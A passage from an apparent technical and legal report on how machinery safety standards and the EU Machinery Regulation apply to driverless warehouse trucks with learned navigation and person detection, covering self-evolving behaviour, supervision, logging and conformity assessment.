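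For a learned policy that issues speed and steering commands, the developer would have to replace the parameter ranges. The developer could instead write a plan that fixes the network's design, its sensors, the sources of training data and the training procedure, and accept a new version only if it achieves stated test results. FDA takes a similar approach to retraining. With this plan, the safety case would depend more on the tests, which provide weaker evidence about rare events than a tight bound on one understood parameter does.

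The suspension rule depends on someone noticing that the site has changed. If nobody tells the safety engineer that the packing station has moved, the trucks will run under a plan that no longer fits the hall. The plant can reduce this risk by requiring the engineer's signature before anyone moves a workstation, and by having the monitoring software report any aisle where the number of people detected suddenly rises.

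## What industrial standards say about learning functions

A standard can leave learning unmentioned, exclude it from its scope, restrict it or set conditions for it. The manufacturer has to assess every hazard of the truck, including those the standard does not mention, so a standard's silence on learning does not amount to permission. Excluding learning from the scope does not prohibit it, but the manufacturer then needs evidence beyond compliance with the standard to address the hazards of learning.

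ISO 3691-4 already works this way for cold stores. It does not cover the extra hazards of severe conditions such as freezers, and TÜV Rheinland explains that the designer of a truck for such places must do an additional assessment.

### The history of ISO 3691-4

The European standard EN 1525 appeared in 1997 (Pilz, 2021). The first edition of ISO 3691-4 replaced it in February 2020, introducing performance levels and, as TÜV Rheinland notes, adding the confined zone to the two kinds of zone that EN 1525 had defined. The second edition followed in June 2023. Among its main changes, ISO names a list of significant hazards that the standard does not cover, which does not include learning.

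*How to guarantee safe operation of AGV and AMRs systems* (Dossogne, 2023) places ISO 3691-4 within a system of three types of standard. Type A standards, such as ISO 12100 on risk assessment, apply to all machines. Type B standards deal with one safety aspect or protective device. Type C standards, such as ISO 3691-4, cover one kind of machine and take precedence where they differ from the other two. About forty type A and type B standards support ISO 3691-4, so one of those could also address learning.

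### What the 2023 edition requires when something changes

ISO sells the full text of the standard, but its free preview shows the scope, the contents list, most of the definitions and the list of supporting standards. The scope, the contents list and the list of supporting standards do not mention learning or artificial intelligence.

The contents list shows which clauses concern changes. The instruction handbook must have a section on truck modification, and the manufacturer must give information on the application, the floor and putting the truck into service. The exact wording of these clauses is in the paid text, but the headings and definitions show which parts of an assessment depend on each kind of change.

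| What changes | Parts of the assessment that depend on it | How learning could be involved |
|---|---|---|
| The truck | Braking, stability and dynamic tests | A new policy turns or brakes more sharply than the tested one |
| The load | Rated capacity, stability, and the area that truck and load sweep | A learned fleet manager gives a truck loads it rarely carried before |
| The route | Clearances, floor condition and type of zone | A learned cost layer sends trucks down another aisle |
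| The zone | Preparation of the operating zone under the mandatory Annex A, and commissioning | The trucks keep using routes that suited the old layout |

Changes of load or route can have the same effect. In an invented example, a truck carries a load 1.2 m across down the middle of an aisle 2.4 m wide. It has 600 mm free on each side, more than the 500 mm that the 2020 edition requires for driving at rated speed. With a load 1.5 m across, it has only 450 mm. A learned path that drifts towards a rack also reduces the clearance. An operator would probably notice the wider load and ask whether it was allowed, but nobody has to approve the truck's new path.

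Rules about modification assume that a person decides to make a change and can consult the manufacturer or repeat a test when they do. Online learning changes the vehicle's navigation without anyone making that decision, so there is no moment at which to do either.

### The exclusion in the 2026 draft

ISO's working group on driverless trucks began revising the standard in December 2023, six months after the second edition appeared. ISO registered the draft in April 2026, and the German public enquiry ran until 9 September. The committee can still change the text in response to comments, so manufacturers cannot yet treat it as final.

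In the draft's scope section, ISO states that the document does not cover significant hazards related to "self-evolving behaviour or logic (e.g, artificial intelligence)". ISO did not address such hazards in the 2023 edition, but in the draft it acknowledges this gap in its requirements. The draft does not forbid the sale or use of a truck that learns.

The size of the gap depends on how one reads the phrase. On a narrow reading, "self-evolving" means the behaviour develops after delivery. A frozen navigation policy would then be an ordinary part of the truck, and only a policy or cost layer that learns online would raise the excluded hazards. On a broad reading, the words in brackets cover all artificial intelligence, including a network that no longer changes. Offline updates fall between the two readings, since the policy evolves from one version to the next but not by itself.

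The narrow reading fits the rest of the scope better. The draft covers trucks "controlled by automation, independent of their level of autonomy", where, according to a note, the level refers to the type of navigation. It would be odd to cover every type of navigation but exclude the hazards of a fixed policy because it was produced by training. But the bracketed example does not distinguish between frozen and changing systems, so a cautious manufacturer would prepare separate evidence for both until the committee clarifies the wording.

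Two neighbouring items in the list exclude hazards related to "protection against corruption" and to the "supervisory function". Both phrases, like the wording of the exclusion for learning functions, come from the EU's new Machinery Regulation, and the draft has an annex that matches its clauses to that law. The committee may therefore have been marking which legal requirements the standard does not fulfil. In that case, the exclusion would not be a judgement on whether learning trucks can be safe.

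A designer who looks up the draft in the Serbian standards catalogue could miss the exclusion, because the entry there still shows ISO's scope from 2023. The British and German entries have the new wording.

Other parts of the draft are relevant to learning but do not mention it. According to the contents list in DIN's *Flurförderzeuge* (2026), the German edition of the draft, Annex A now contains requirements for integrating trucks into a site. It has headings on pedestrian traffic and on objects expected in the path, and a table of minimum performance levels for safety functions at integration. A new Annex J gives an alternative way to demonstrate PL b for managing clearances with the truck's localisation system, with headings on map errors and on checking the clearances.

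Annex J matters for any truck that learns a map, because if the safety system uses that map to determine clearance, errors in the map become safety errors. A cost layer that changes every night should therefore be in a separate file that the clearance function never reads. Otherwise, an update meant to shorten trips could alter a function that has to meet a performance level.

### North America: three standards and three subjects

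North American practice divides the field differently. Pilz names ANSI/ITSDF B56.5 (2019 edition) for AGVs and R15.08-1 (2020) for AMRs.

B56.5 covers driverless guided vehicles and the automated functions of trucks that also have a driver, and sets separate duties for users and manufacturers. B56.1, the related standard for trucks with drivers, requires the manufacturer's written approval before a user makes a change that may affect capacity, stability or safe operation. If the same principle were applied to driverless trucks, a manufacturer could release a new policy after assessing it, but it would be unclear how to treat a change made by the truck itself.

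The R15.08 series, from the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), covers industrial mobile robots. Part 1 covers the robot as a product. Part 2, from 2023, covers its integration into a system and a particular application, where most questions about routes and zones arise. The series sorts robots by build. Type A is a mobile platform alone, type B has an attachment such as a conveyor, and type C carries a robot arm.

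UL 3100 is a product safety standard for battery-powered automated mobile platforms. It mainly covers hazards such as electric shock, fire and battery faults, and a change to the navigation policy does not affect most of these. But a policy that drives the vehicle harder could heat the motors or the battery more than the tested duty cycle did.

These standards define the vehicles they cover by path, build or power source, and none of them is about learning. A vehicle that learns can therefore comply with them, but compliance does not show that its learning is safe. UL 4600, the standard on safety cases for autonomous products, addresses machine learning. A truck maker could use it alongside the other standards to argue that the vehicle's learning is safe.

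The division between AGVs and AMRs causes a problem when an update changes how a vehicle navigates. Suppose a manufacturer delivers a truck that waits on its fixed route when something blocks it, and later installs a learned planner that drives around the obstacle. Under ISO 3691-4, the truck is a driverless industrial truck both before and after the update. In North America, B56.5 usually covers AGVs and R15.08 usually covers AMRs, so the update moves the truck from the first standard towards the second. The manufacturer then has to work out which requirements the truck has never been tested against.

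### What ISO 13849-1 assumes about software

Functional safety standards apply to the parts of a control system that carry out safety functions. ISO 13849-1 is written for safety software that people specify, write and check, and that then stays unchanged. Development follows the V-model. Engineers first specify what the software must do, design it and divide it into modules. They then test the modules, the assembled program and the finished safety function, each against the matching specification. For PL c and d, the standard also requires measures such as configuration management, code reviews and extended functional tests. If engineers modify the software, they must analyse the impact of the change and repeat the affected steps.

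The standard gives no method for machine learning, and a learned safety function is difficult to handle at both ends of the V-model, starting with the specification. For a laser scanner, an engineer can specify that an object of a given size and reflectivity within the protective field must trigger a stop. For a camera with a neural network, the requirement is to detect "a person", and nobody can list every posture, garment and kind of lighting that this includes. The training data serve as the specification instead, so the requirement leaves out any posture that the data do not contain.

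ISO 13849-1 also has rules for parameters, which are the closest it comes to addressing learning. The standard treats setting safety-related parameters by software as part of the safety design. It calls for a dedicated tool that prevents unauthorised changes, checks that values are in the valid range and guards against corrupted data. Safety-related parameters include the lengths of protective fields and the truck speeds at which the fields switch. A program that learned to shorten the fields because the truck stopped too often would be changing them outside that procedure. The same program could adjust the local planner's speed weight without changing any safety-related parameter.

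### What IEC 61508 says about artificial intelligence

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. For functions that must work often or continuously, SIL 2 has the same range of dangerous failures per hour as PL d, so SIL 2 is the relevant level for detecting people in front of a truck.

Part 3, on software, lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" in a table of techniques for designing a program's architecture. The 2010 edition makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1, and classes it as not recommended at SIL 2, 3 and 4. It gives the same ratings to dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges its software during operation to carry on after a fault. A designer may still use a technique that is not recommended, but should give the reasons in the safety planning and agree them with the assessor.

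This entry is about using artificial intelligence to respond to faults inside a system. It was not written for a network that recognises people, and it does not apply to a navigation policy outside the safety system. Engineers sometimes overstate its scope by citing it as proof that IEC 61508 rules out artificial intelligence. The rest of the standard is a bigger obstacle to learned detection than this entry.

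At SIL 2, the standard highly recommends tests that run every statement of the program at least once. In a conventional program, this reveals code that nobody has tested. A neural network, however, is a short program that multiplies and adds millions of stored numbers. A single image can run every statement, whether the network has learned to recognise people or contains random numbers, so running every statement does not show what the network has learned.

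The rules on modification restrict learning during operation more directly. Each modification requires an authorised request that describes the change, the reasons for it and the hazards it may affect. An impact analysis follows, and if the change affects safety, the developers must return to the appropriate phase of development and repeat the phases after it. An offline update of a learned safety function can follow this procedure, even if slowly. A function that updates itself after every shift is modified each time without a request, an impact analysis or renewed verification.

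### The rule for control systems outside the safety function

IEC 61508 also covers a machine's ordinary control system, which on a truck includes navigation. If failures of the control system trigger the safety function, and the manufacturer does not want to develop the control system as a safety system, four conditions apply. The manufacturer must support the claimed rate of dangerous failures with evidence, claim a rate no lower than $10^{-5}$ per hour, take all reasonably foreseeable dangerous failures into account, and keep the control system independent of the safety function.

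For the hypothetical fleet of 100 trucks that run around the clock, the lowest permitted rate gives

$$876{,}000 \text{ hours} \times 10^{-5} \approx 9$$

dangerous failures of navigation a year. The safety case has to show that the trucks are acceptably safe with at least that many, however good the navigation seems to be. This is a sensible way to treat a learned policy, because the argument never depends on the policy being nearly perfect.

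Frequent updates make even $10^{-5}$ hard to support from operating experience. The invented fleet, which is updated weekly, would have to run a single version for more than 62 weeks without a dangerous failure. The manufacturer would do better to assume a higher rate, such as one dangerous failure per 1,000 hours, and design the protective system to cope with it. If the safety case holds at that rate, an update that performs moderately worse does not invalidate it.

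### Two reports on artificial intelligence and safety

ISO/IEC TR 5469, from 2024, was written to bring artificial intelligence and functional safety together. It is a technical report, so it informs and advises but contains no requirements. It asks two questions about an application. The first is what role the artificial intelligence plays:

- **Level A:** it is part of the safety system in operation. At A1 it can make the decision of the safety function automatically, and at A2 it cannot, for example because it only helps with diagnosis.
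- **Level B:** developers use it only while they create the safety system. B1 and B2 again depend on whether automatic decisions are possible.
- **Level C:** it is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly.
- **Level D:** it is outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because the two are sufficiently separate.

The second question is how far known methods can assure the technology. Developers can assure class I technology with existing functional safety standards. Those standards are not enough for class II, but developers can identify the properties the system needs and find methods that achieve them. No such set of properties and methods is known for class III.

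A learned rule with six branches, each of which an engineer can read and test, might belong to class I. A large network that recognises people is at best in class II, and that requires evidence about its data, robustness and behaviour in unfamiliar scenes. Better methods can move an application from class III to class II.

The report discusses several measures, including switching to a backup function, as in a Simplex architecture, and constraining the artificial intelligence, as a safety filter does. The supervising part then performs the safety function and must meet the performance level without relying on the learned part.

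TR 5469 contains no general ban on learning during operation, but a changing model makes it harder to argue for class II, because the methods used to assure one version may not have been applied to the next. A developer would have to show that those methods hold for every model the learning procedure can produce.

ISO and IEC have also been working on a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that is meant to turn such advice into requirements. Its three planned parts cover requirements, guidance and examples. They were still drafts in 2025, so a manufacturer would need to check which have since been published before citing them. A technical specification carries more weight than a report but needs less agreement among countries than a full international standard.

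ISO/TR 22100-5 (2021) describes how machine learning fits into a risk assessment of machinery in general under ISO 12100. It applies to machines whose learning functions work within specified limits, but not to those designed to act beyond such limits with unpredictable effects. It also excludes safety systems that use artificial intelligence, such as safety sensors.

*Fahrerlose Transportsysteme und mobile Roboter* (2023), a guide from the Austrian accident insurer AUVA, compares AGVs with and without artificial intelligence under the headings of ISO 12100. The ordinary vehicle follows given routes, while the one with artificial intelligence varies its route and speed, optimising them for distances, known surroundings and obstacles. Because it has no single route, the assessor has to set its limits of use as ranges, such as a top speed for each aisle. AUVA adds that one can judge artificial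 intelligence only in the context of its task and the machine it runs on.

### Four designs compared

The table applies these documents to four ways of using learning in a truck. The levels and classes are interpretations, because TR 5469 does not assess particular trucks.

| Design | Role and class under TR 5469 | What ISO 13849-1 and IEC 61508 ask for | If it learns during operation |
|---|---|---|---|
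| Learned route choice | Level C, because routes affect how often the truck has to stop for people | No performance level for the route software; rated functions for any zone limits that protect people | No direct ban; the site assessment must cover every route the truck can choose |
| Learned local planner behind a fixed scanner | Level C | Scanner, controller and brakes at PL d, independent of the planner | No direct ban; speed, turning and field selection need fixed limits |
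| Learned person detection, frozen model | Level A1, class II at best | The whole detection function at PL d, with a specification and verification that are hard to provide for a network | Does not arise; each new version is a modification |
| Learned person detection that keeps updating | Level A1, probably class III | The same, for every model that can result | Conflicts with the modification procedure; no established way to show PL d |

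The first two designs belong in level C rather than level D. Neither changes the safety system, but the truck that learned to use aisle B needed its protective stop more often, which is the indirect influence that level C describes. Level D would fit a learned function such as predicting when the battery needs replacing, provided that it could not command any movement.

The word "fixed" limits which designs belong in the second row. If the learned planner also selects the protective field, or if its computer can delay the scanner's signal, part of the safety function is in the planner and the design belongs in level A.

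For the third design, both the sensor and the network are problems. The supporting standards that ISO lists for the 2023 edition include product standards for light barriers and laser scanners, but none for cameras that recognise people, so a manufacturer would have to build much of the safety argument itself. It could avoid this by keeping the scanner as the rated function and adding the learned camera as a second layer that can slow or stop the truck but never cancel a stop. The camera would then be at level C, and would still help with people above the scan plane or about to step out.

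The fourth design has the least support. The extra layer also helps here, because a camera that learns to recognise workers' new winter clothing can improve the truck's behaviour without performing the safety function. The camera's recognition could still get worse, and if the policy had learned to drive faster where the camera usually gave early warning, the scanner would have to handle more difficult encounters.

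### Whether separating navigation from safety is enough

One position is that the standards already accommodate learning, because they separate navigation from the safety functions. ISO 3691-4 covers vehicles that plan their own paths, and sets no performance level for steering. It defines a virtual bumper as a contactless detection zone around the truck, and the definition includes a signal that makes the truck change its path or speed, so the standard already covers trucks that react to people in different ways. The tests are also defined by type of motion rather than by route. The draft that DIN published specifies how to arrange the test body for driving straight, driving in curves and pivoting, and for the automatic selection of detection fields. If the truck passes these tests at its highest speed and heaviest load, it doesn't matter to the test whether a programmer or a training procedure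 chose the path.

The opposing position is that a site assessment presupposes stable behaviour. Someone measures the clearances, classifies the zones and commissions the system for the routes and walking habits expected at the time. In the definition that Dossogne quotes, the safety of a driverless truck does not depend on an operator, so there is no driver to notice that a new route is unsuitable. Control Engineering argues that existing risk assessment criteria are becoming impossible to apply to connected factories with many interacting machines, and that manufacturers and users need a new approach. The article does not discuss learning, but trucks that learn from each other's data are an example of the connected machines it describes.

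The two positions concern different parts of the assessment. Separation is sufficient for assessing the truck, provided that the learned policy stays within the speeds, loads and types of motion tested. Assessing the site requires more, because the scanner's performance level does not show whether an aisle is wide enough or where people work.

How serious this is depends on what the integrator assessed at commissioning. Suppose a hall has 12 aisles and the trucks normally use four of them. If the integrator measures only those four, the first trip through a fifth aisle is outside the assessment. Suppose instead that the integrator measures all 12, finds that three have less than 500 mm of clearance, and blocks those three with a limit that learning cannot change. The trucks can then learn to use any of the other nine without invalidating the measurements. The second assessment takes three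 times as many measurements, but an AMR needs it even without learning.

Even the second assessment does not cover how often trucks meet people. The clearance rules depend on free space, speed and detection, so an aisle can satisfy them whether trucks use it once a day or 200 times. Only the risk assessment under ISO 12100 would reflect the difference, because it includes people's exposure, so it has to state the highest traffic assumed for each aisle.

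## What EU law requires of machines that change their own behaviour

The draft of ISO 3691-4 excludes the hazards of self-evolving behaviour, but EU law still requires manufacturers that sell trucks in the European Union to address them. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. The law firm Gowling WLG notes in *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) that there is no transition period, so even trucks of existing models must meet the new rules if the manufacturer sells them after that date.

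The old directive assumes that a driver or operator is responsible for a machine's movement. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2022) published a marked-up draft of the new law that lists this as a gap, along with two others: software updates can change how a machine behaves after it is sold, and manufacturers may be unable to assess machine learning fully beforehand.

The regulation uses the term "self-evolving behaviour" but does not define it. All machines with such behaviour must meet general requirements. Only those whose self-evolving part ensures a safety function also need an independent assessment.

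### Changes that a machine may not make to itself

Section 1.2.1 of the essential health and safety requirements in Annex III covers control systems. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even during a learning phase.

The rule applies only to changes that could be hazardous, so it does not ban learning itself. It first appears in the sentence about the limits of safety functions, but the section later repeats it without mentioning them, so it also covers changes outside those functions, such as changes to a learned cost layer or speed weight.

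The rule's strictness depends on the meaning of "hazardous situation", which the regulation doesn't define. In ISO 12100, it means circumstances in which a person is exposed to a hazard. Taken literally, this would bar almost every new route near people, and ordinary trucks as well, because the section requires all control systems to prevent hazardous situations. A more workable reading is that a change is unlawful if it could create a risk that the assessed protective measures do not adequately reduce. The move to aisle B would then be unlawful if the assessment assumed almost no traffic past the packing station, but lawful if it had covered 200 passes a day and found the risk acceptable.

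Section 1.2.1 also requires that protective devices remain fully effective or give a stop command, and that nothing prevent the machine from stopping after that command. A learned policy therefore must not delay or cancel a protective stop.

### Task, movement space and correction

A self-evolving control system must not make the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space". The manufacturer could define a truck's task as carrying pallets of up to 800 kg and its movement space as nine named aisles. A heavy penalty for routes through the other aisles would not meet this duty, so the truck needs a limit that learning can't change.

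Neither the limit on space nor the clearance rules in ISO 3691-4 restrict how often a truck uses an aisle. The manufacturer has to address extra traffic through the risk assessment and the rule on hazardous changes.

It must also be possible at all times to correct the machine to maintain its inherent safety. The regulation does not specify a method. An emergency stop would end the immediate danger but would not correct a policy that repeats the same mistake after the truck restarts. The manufacturer would also need a way to restore an assessed version or switch learning off that works even when the truck has lost its network connection.

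Section 1.1.6 also requires self-evolving machines, where relevant, to respond appropriately to people and to communicate their planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way. A truck could, for example, project an arrow onto the floor before it turns. The annex defines operators as people who install, run, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine, which excludes a picker who only walks past. The picker would still benefit from the arrow, especially if the truck has recently learned a new route.

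### What the truck has to record

Every machine must have a log of interventions and of the versions of safety software uploaded after delivery, covering five years from each upload. A self-evolving machine with a software-based safety system must also be able to record data on how that system reaches its safety-related decisions, and those data must remain available for one year after collection.

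Suppose a manufacturer uploads new detection software on 1 March 2027, and a truck running it encounters a picker on 10 March. The version log must show the upload until 1 March 2032, but data on how the software reacted to the picker need only be kept for a year. An investigator who arrives two years after the encounter could find out which version the truck was running, but perhaps not what it had detected.

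The regulation does not state how detailed the decision data must be. A hypothetical detector that makes ten decisions a second, eight hours a day for 300 days, would make about 86 million decisions in a year. At 200 bytes each, they would take up 17 gigabytes per truck. Storing a 100-kilobyte image with each decision would take 8.6 terabytes.

The five-year log covers safety software, so it does not clearly include a navigation policy that performs no safety function. Section 1.1.9 partly fills this gap by requiring the machine to collect evidence of any modification to its installed software or configuration, but it sets no retention period. Read literally, the section could require a truck that learns after every trip to collect evidence of every update.

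Both retention rules serve only to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. They give neither the plant's safety officer nor an injured worker a right to see the data. A plant that wants to investigate its own near misses should agree on access in the purchase contract.

### Supervising trucks without a driver

Annex III also has rules for autonomous mobile machinery, which performs its safety functions without constant interaction with an operator. Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function that sends information to a remote supervisor. The supervisor may use it only to stop or start the machine, or to move it to a safe position and state. The supervisor can give these commands only when they can see the machine's surroundings, directly or indirectly, and the machine's protective devices are working.

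The machine must alert the supervisor to present or impending danger that calls for intervention, and it may not operate while the supervisory function is inactive. These rules do not require someone to watch each truck continuously.

A manufacturer has to decide which events need an alert. If 50 trucks each make 20 protective stops in an eight-hour day and report them all, the supervisor receives an alert about every 29 seconds and will probably begin to ignore them. If the trucks report only the stops they can't resolve themselves, the supervisor may never notice that the trucks have moved to aisle B. This kind of supervision is better for detecting a blocked or malfunctioning truck than a gradual change in the whole fleet, which requires someone to examine the statistics.

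### When a third party has to assess the machine

Annex I lists the machines that need stricter assessment. For those in Part A, the manufacturer must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU country has authorised to assess products. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025), two entries concern learning. The first covers safety components with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. The second covers machines with such systems built in. For these machines, the notified body assesses only those systems, not the whole truck.

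The notified body can examine the design, assess the manufacturer's full quality system or verify an individual unit. If a truck maker buys a learning detector that has already passed a third-party assessment, the truck should not need its own third-party assessment merely because it contains the detector. This follows from recital 54, part of the law's introductory explanations, which help to interpret the articles but do not create duties by themselves.

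Annex I does not list driverless trucks as such, so a manufacturer can assess its own truck if the navigation policy learns but the safety scanner stays fixed. The scanner falls under Part B, which includes protective devices that detect people. Its maker may assess it without a notified body only by applying harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

The regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase the risk. Whatever it is called, a learned policy performs a safety function if the risk assessment relies on it to slow the truck at gaps between racks, but not if a separate, rated speed limit provides that protection.

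| Learning part of the truck | General duties for self-evolving machines | Mandatory notified body |
|---|---|---|
| Cost layer that learns online | Yes | No, if fixed equipment provides the protection |
| Navigation policy that learns online behind a fixed scanner | Yes | No, if the risk assessment does not rely on the policy for protection |
| Safety filter that learns its own $\alpha$ online | Yes | Yes, if the manufacturer relies on it to protect people |
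| Person detector that learns online | Yes | Yes, if it ensures a safety function |
| Frozen person detector | Disputed | Disputed when built into the truck by its manufacturer |

An extra camera that only slows the truck before the scanner acts is a borderline case. An authority might regard this slowing as a safety function because its purpose is to reduce risk.

### Whether a frozen model is self-evolving

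The testing company Intertek argues in *Embracing a safety-first approach that addresses the inherent complexities of AI systems* (2025) that the term covers most machine-learning systems, including policies frozen after reinforcement learning. Intertek sees the risk as coming from complex behaviour that emerged through training, whether or not training continues after delivery. Gowling WLG also writes that any machine using machine learning for safety functions will need a notified body.

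Recital 55 limits the third-party rules to self-evolving systems. It excludes software "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to execute certain automated functions. A frozen network meets the first condition because it no longer learns. It may not meet the second, because its rules came from training rather than from a programmer, so the recital alone does not settle whether the third-party rules apply to it.

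The rest of the wording favours the narrow reading. The entries in Annex I require self-evolving behaviour as well as machine learning, and the first requirement would be redundant if every trained model were self-evolving. Annex III refers to an intended evolution during the machine's lifecycle and to the machine's learning phase. These phrases describe change in the product better than they describe training that ended before its sale.

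Intertek has a better argument from the law's purpose. Recital 54 justifies third-party assessment partly by citing data dependency and opacity, and a frozen network has both. This is a good reason to include frozen models in the law, but weaker evidence that legislators did so. Intertek cites no provision that includes them. It also sells assessments of AI systems, so a broad reading would bring it business.

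On balance, the wording supports excluding a frozen model, as well as an offline update if a developer retrains the model and decides when to install it. "Partially self-evolving" could still include a system that retrains and installs new versions automatically, even if it does so while the truck is stationary.

The dispute may have little practical effect for a frozen detector sold separately. The detector falls under Part B as a protective device, so it needs a notified body unless a harmonised standard covers all its requirements. But the Part B entry appears not to apply to a frozen detector that a truck maker builds for its own trucks, because the regulation defines a safety component as something placed on the market separately. Under the narrow reading, the truck maker could then do its own assessment, while under Intertek's reading it would need a notified body. It should get advice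 from a notified body and the responsible authority before it sells the truck.

### Planned learning and substantial modification

A manufacturer has to assess planned learning before it sells the truck. Under Annex III, the risk assessment must include hazards foreseeable at that time from the intended evolution of the machine's behaviour. Recital 32 also covers software updates that the manufacturer already foresees. The assessment for a truck that will learn routes should therefore cover every aisle it may use and the heaviest traffic it may bring to them.

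It makes sense for the manufacturer to have this duty because it chooses the learning method and can build in fixed limits before anyone encounters the truck. If several machines operate as an integral whole, the assessment must also include risks from their interactions. A learned fleet manager that can send ten trucks through one aisle could create such a risk.

A later change is a substantial modification only if it meets all these conditions:

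1. Someone makes it, physically or digitally, after the machine has gone on the market or into service.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
3. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
4. It requires either added guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or additional measures to ensure the machine's stability or strength.

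Anyone who carries out such a modification becomes legally responsible as the manufacturer of the modified machine, and must carry out the conformity assessment, prepare the technical documentation and declare conformity on their sole responsibility. The regulation exempts non-professionals who modify machines for their own use, which will rarely apply to a warehouse company. Leaving out a guard does not avoid the duty, because the test is whether the change requires one.

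The fourth condition excludes some dangerous changes. If retraining makes trucks pass people too closely and restoring the old speed limit solves the problem, the change may not be substantial, because it requires no additional device. Article 17 sets a lower threshold for importers and distributors, who become manufacturers if they modify a product in a way that might affect its compliance, even if the modification does not meet all four conditions.

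When a truck learns by itself, there may be no person who modifies it. If the manufacturer supplied the learning function, the manufacturer most plausibly remains responsible. The warehouse company would not become the manufacturer merely because the truck learned an unexpected route in its warehouse. But if the company had removed a limit that kept the truck out of an aisle on that route, the company would itself have modified the truck.

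### A vendor's planned update

In a hypothetical example, a vendor sells trucks whose speed weight may range from 1.0 to 1.3, and its risk assessment covers the whole range. A year later, it tests and installs a version with a weight of 1.2. The vendor planned this update before the sale, so it is not a substantial modification. If later data give the vendor reason to believe that the trucks no longer comply, it must immediately correct, withdraw or recall them. If the trucks present a risk to people, it must also inform the authorities.

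The vendor then proposes to raise the top speed from 1.5 to 2.0 m/s, which it had not foreseen. With the braking figures used earlier, the stopping distance rises from 1.58 to 2.60 m, which is longer than the 1.90 m protective field. Recital 32 refers to updates foreseen when the machine goes on the market, which suggests that planning an update later is not enough. Otherwise, the vendor could avoid the rule by writing a plan the day before each update.

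If the truck needs a second scanner connected to the safety controller, the update meets the definition of substantial modification and requires a new conformity assessment. If the existing scanner can monitor a longer field, the case is less clear, because the vendor changes a safety setting but adds no device. Recital 26 refers to significant new protective measures, but the definition in Article 3 is narrower. In either case, the vendor can't safely install the update with the old field.

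A clear change plan, like those the FDA uses for medical devices, would help the vendor show which changes it had foreseen, but it does not replace the risk assessment. Naming "improved navigation" as a future change would prove little, since almost any update could fit that description.

### A warehouse company's own retraining

A warehouse company retrains the command policy with its own logs, although the vendor's instructions do not provide for this. The new policy saves time by making trucks pivot where they used to drive in wide curves. When a truck carries the 3 m load from the earlier example, the load's corners now sweep more than a metre beyond the truck's sides, into a space that the existing scanners do not monitor.

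If people work in the area and the company has to add side scanners and connect them to the safety controller, this is a substantial modification, and the company takes on the manufacturer's duties for those trucks. Because driverless trucks are not in Annex I, the company can normally assess them without a notified body. It still needs enough information about the original design, but the regulation requires the vendor to make its technical documentation available only to authorities and does not require it to do so for customers.

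The result could be different if the company retrained only the cost layer and the trucks moved to aisle B. Blocking that aisle again would remove the added risk without a new protective device, so the company would probably not become the manufacturer. As an employer, it would still have to protect its workers. The vendor might also be at fault for allowing a hazardous change to the settings, which section 1.2.1 required it to prevent.

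Many companies will want to retrain trucks for their own sites, so a vendor could supply a retraining tool. If the vendor assesses the ranges the tool permits and describes them in the instructions, it has foreseen retraining within those ranges. A company that bypasses the tool can't rely on that assessment.

### A person detector that keeps learning

A manufacturer builds a camera system into a truck to stop it for people, and the system keeps learning from images taken in the warehouse. After several winter shifts, it recognises workers in padded jackets more reliably but misses some who are crouching. Because the built-in system ensures a safety function, it belongs to Part A, and a notified body has to assess it before the manufacturer sells the truck.

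The risk assessment must cover both the detector as delivered and how it could change. Section 1.2.1 also requires the manufacturer to prevent updates that could lead to hazardous situations, such as one that makes the detector miss a crouching worker. The manufacturer would have to show beforehand that the learning method cannot produce such an update, or check each update before the truck uses it, in which case the detector would no longer be learning online.

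The third-party entries in Annex I show that legislators did not intend to ban all self-evolving safety systems. However, there is no established way to show that a detector meets PL d if it keeps changing. A notified body can assess the manufacturer's argument, but this does not provide the missing method. Using the camera only as an extra layer in front of a rated scanner avoids this problem, although the camera's legal status could still be disputed.

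### Guidance and harmonised standards in November 2026

The European Commission is preparing an official guide to the regulation. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, an online article last updated on 11 November 2026, reports that the Commission's machinery expert group endorsed four chapters on 5 November. One covers protection against corruption and the safety of control systems, and the other three cover seats and restraints, vibrations, and contact with overhead power lines.

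The guide's chapter on control systems covers only two points of section 1.2.1, resistance to outside influences and the five-year log. It does not cover the ban on hazardous changes during learning or the special duties for self-evolving machines. The editorial group had not fully approved drafts on AI-based safety functions, and the text on autonomous mobile machines was also unfinished. The Commission still planned to publish the complete guide in the fourth quarter of 2026 but had set no date.

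The European Commission confirmed on 27 April that the guide will not be binding, according to the draft minutes of its *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). A clear chapter on frozen models could make assessments more consistent, but a court could still read the regulation differently.

Harmonised standards have more legal effect because they give a presumption of conformity once their references appear in the EU's Official Journal. In April, the Commission had nearly finished reviewing about 670 existing standards for use under the new regulation. It expected to restrict some, particularly those that did not cover new requirements such as those on AI safety. A manufacturer could then still rely on a restricted standard for a truck's brakes, but not for its learning.

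Certifico's *Essential Health and Safety Requirements*, a reprint of Annex III with related standards, links section 1.2.1 to ISO 13849-1 among others. ISO 13849-1 has no method for machine learning, so complying with it can't by itself show that a learning control system meets the section. ISO 3691-4 won't provide the missing method either if its final edition keeps its exclusion. Standards are voluntary, so the truck maker can present other evidence in its technical documentation.

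Standards bodies were also preparing EN 50742 on protection against corruption, with publication planned for October 2026. It addresses sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 and could help manufacturers protect software and its records. Compliance would not show that an authorised learning update is safe, because an uncorrupted update can still make the truck drive badly.

Existing type-examination certificates remain valid until they expire, but the products must also meet the new requirements. According to the European Commission, a notified body can issue a supplementary certificate limited to AI safety, cyber-safety or both. A manufacturer would not have to repeat the whole examination of a scanner just because the law now requires more evidence about its software.

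### The AI Act after the July 2026 Omnibus

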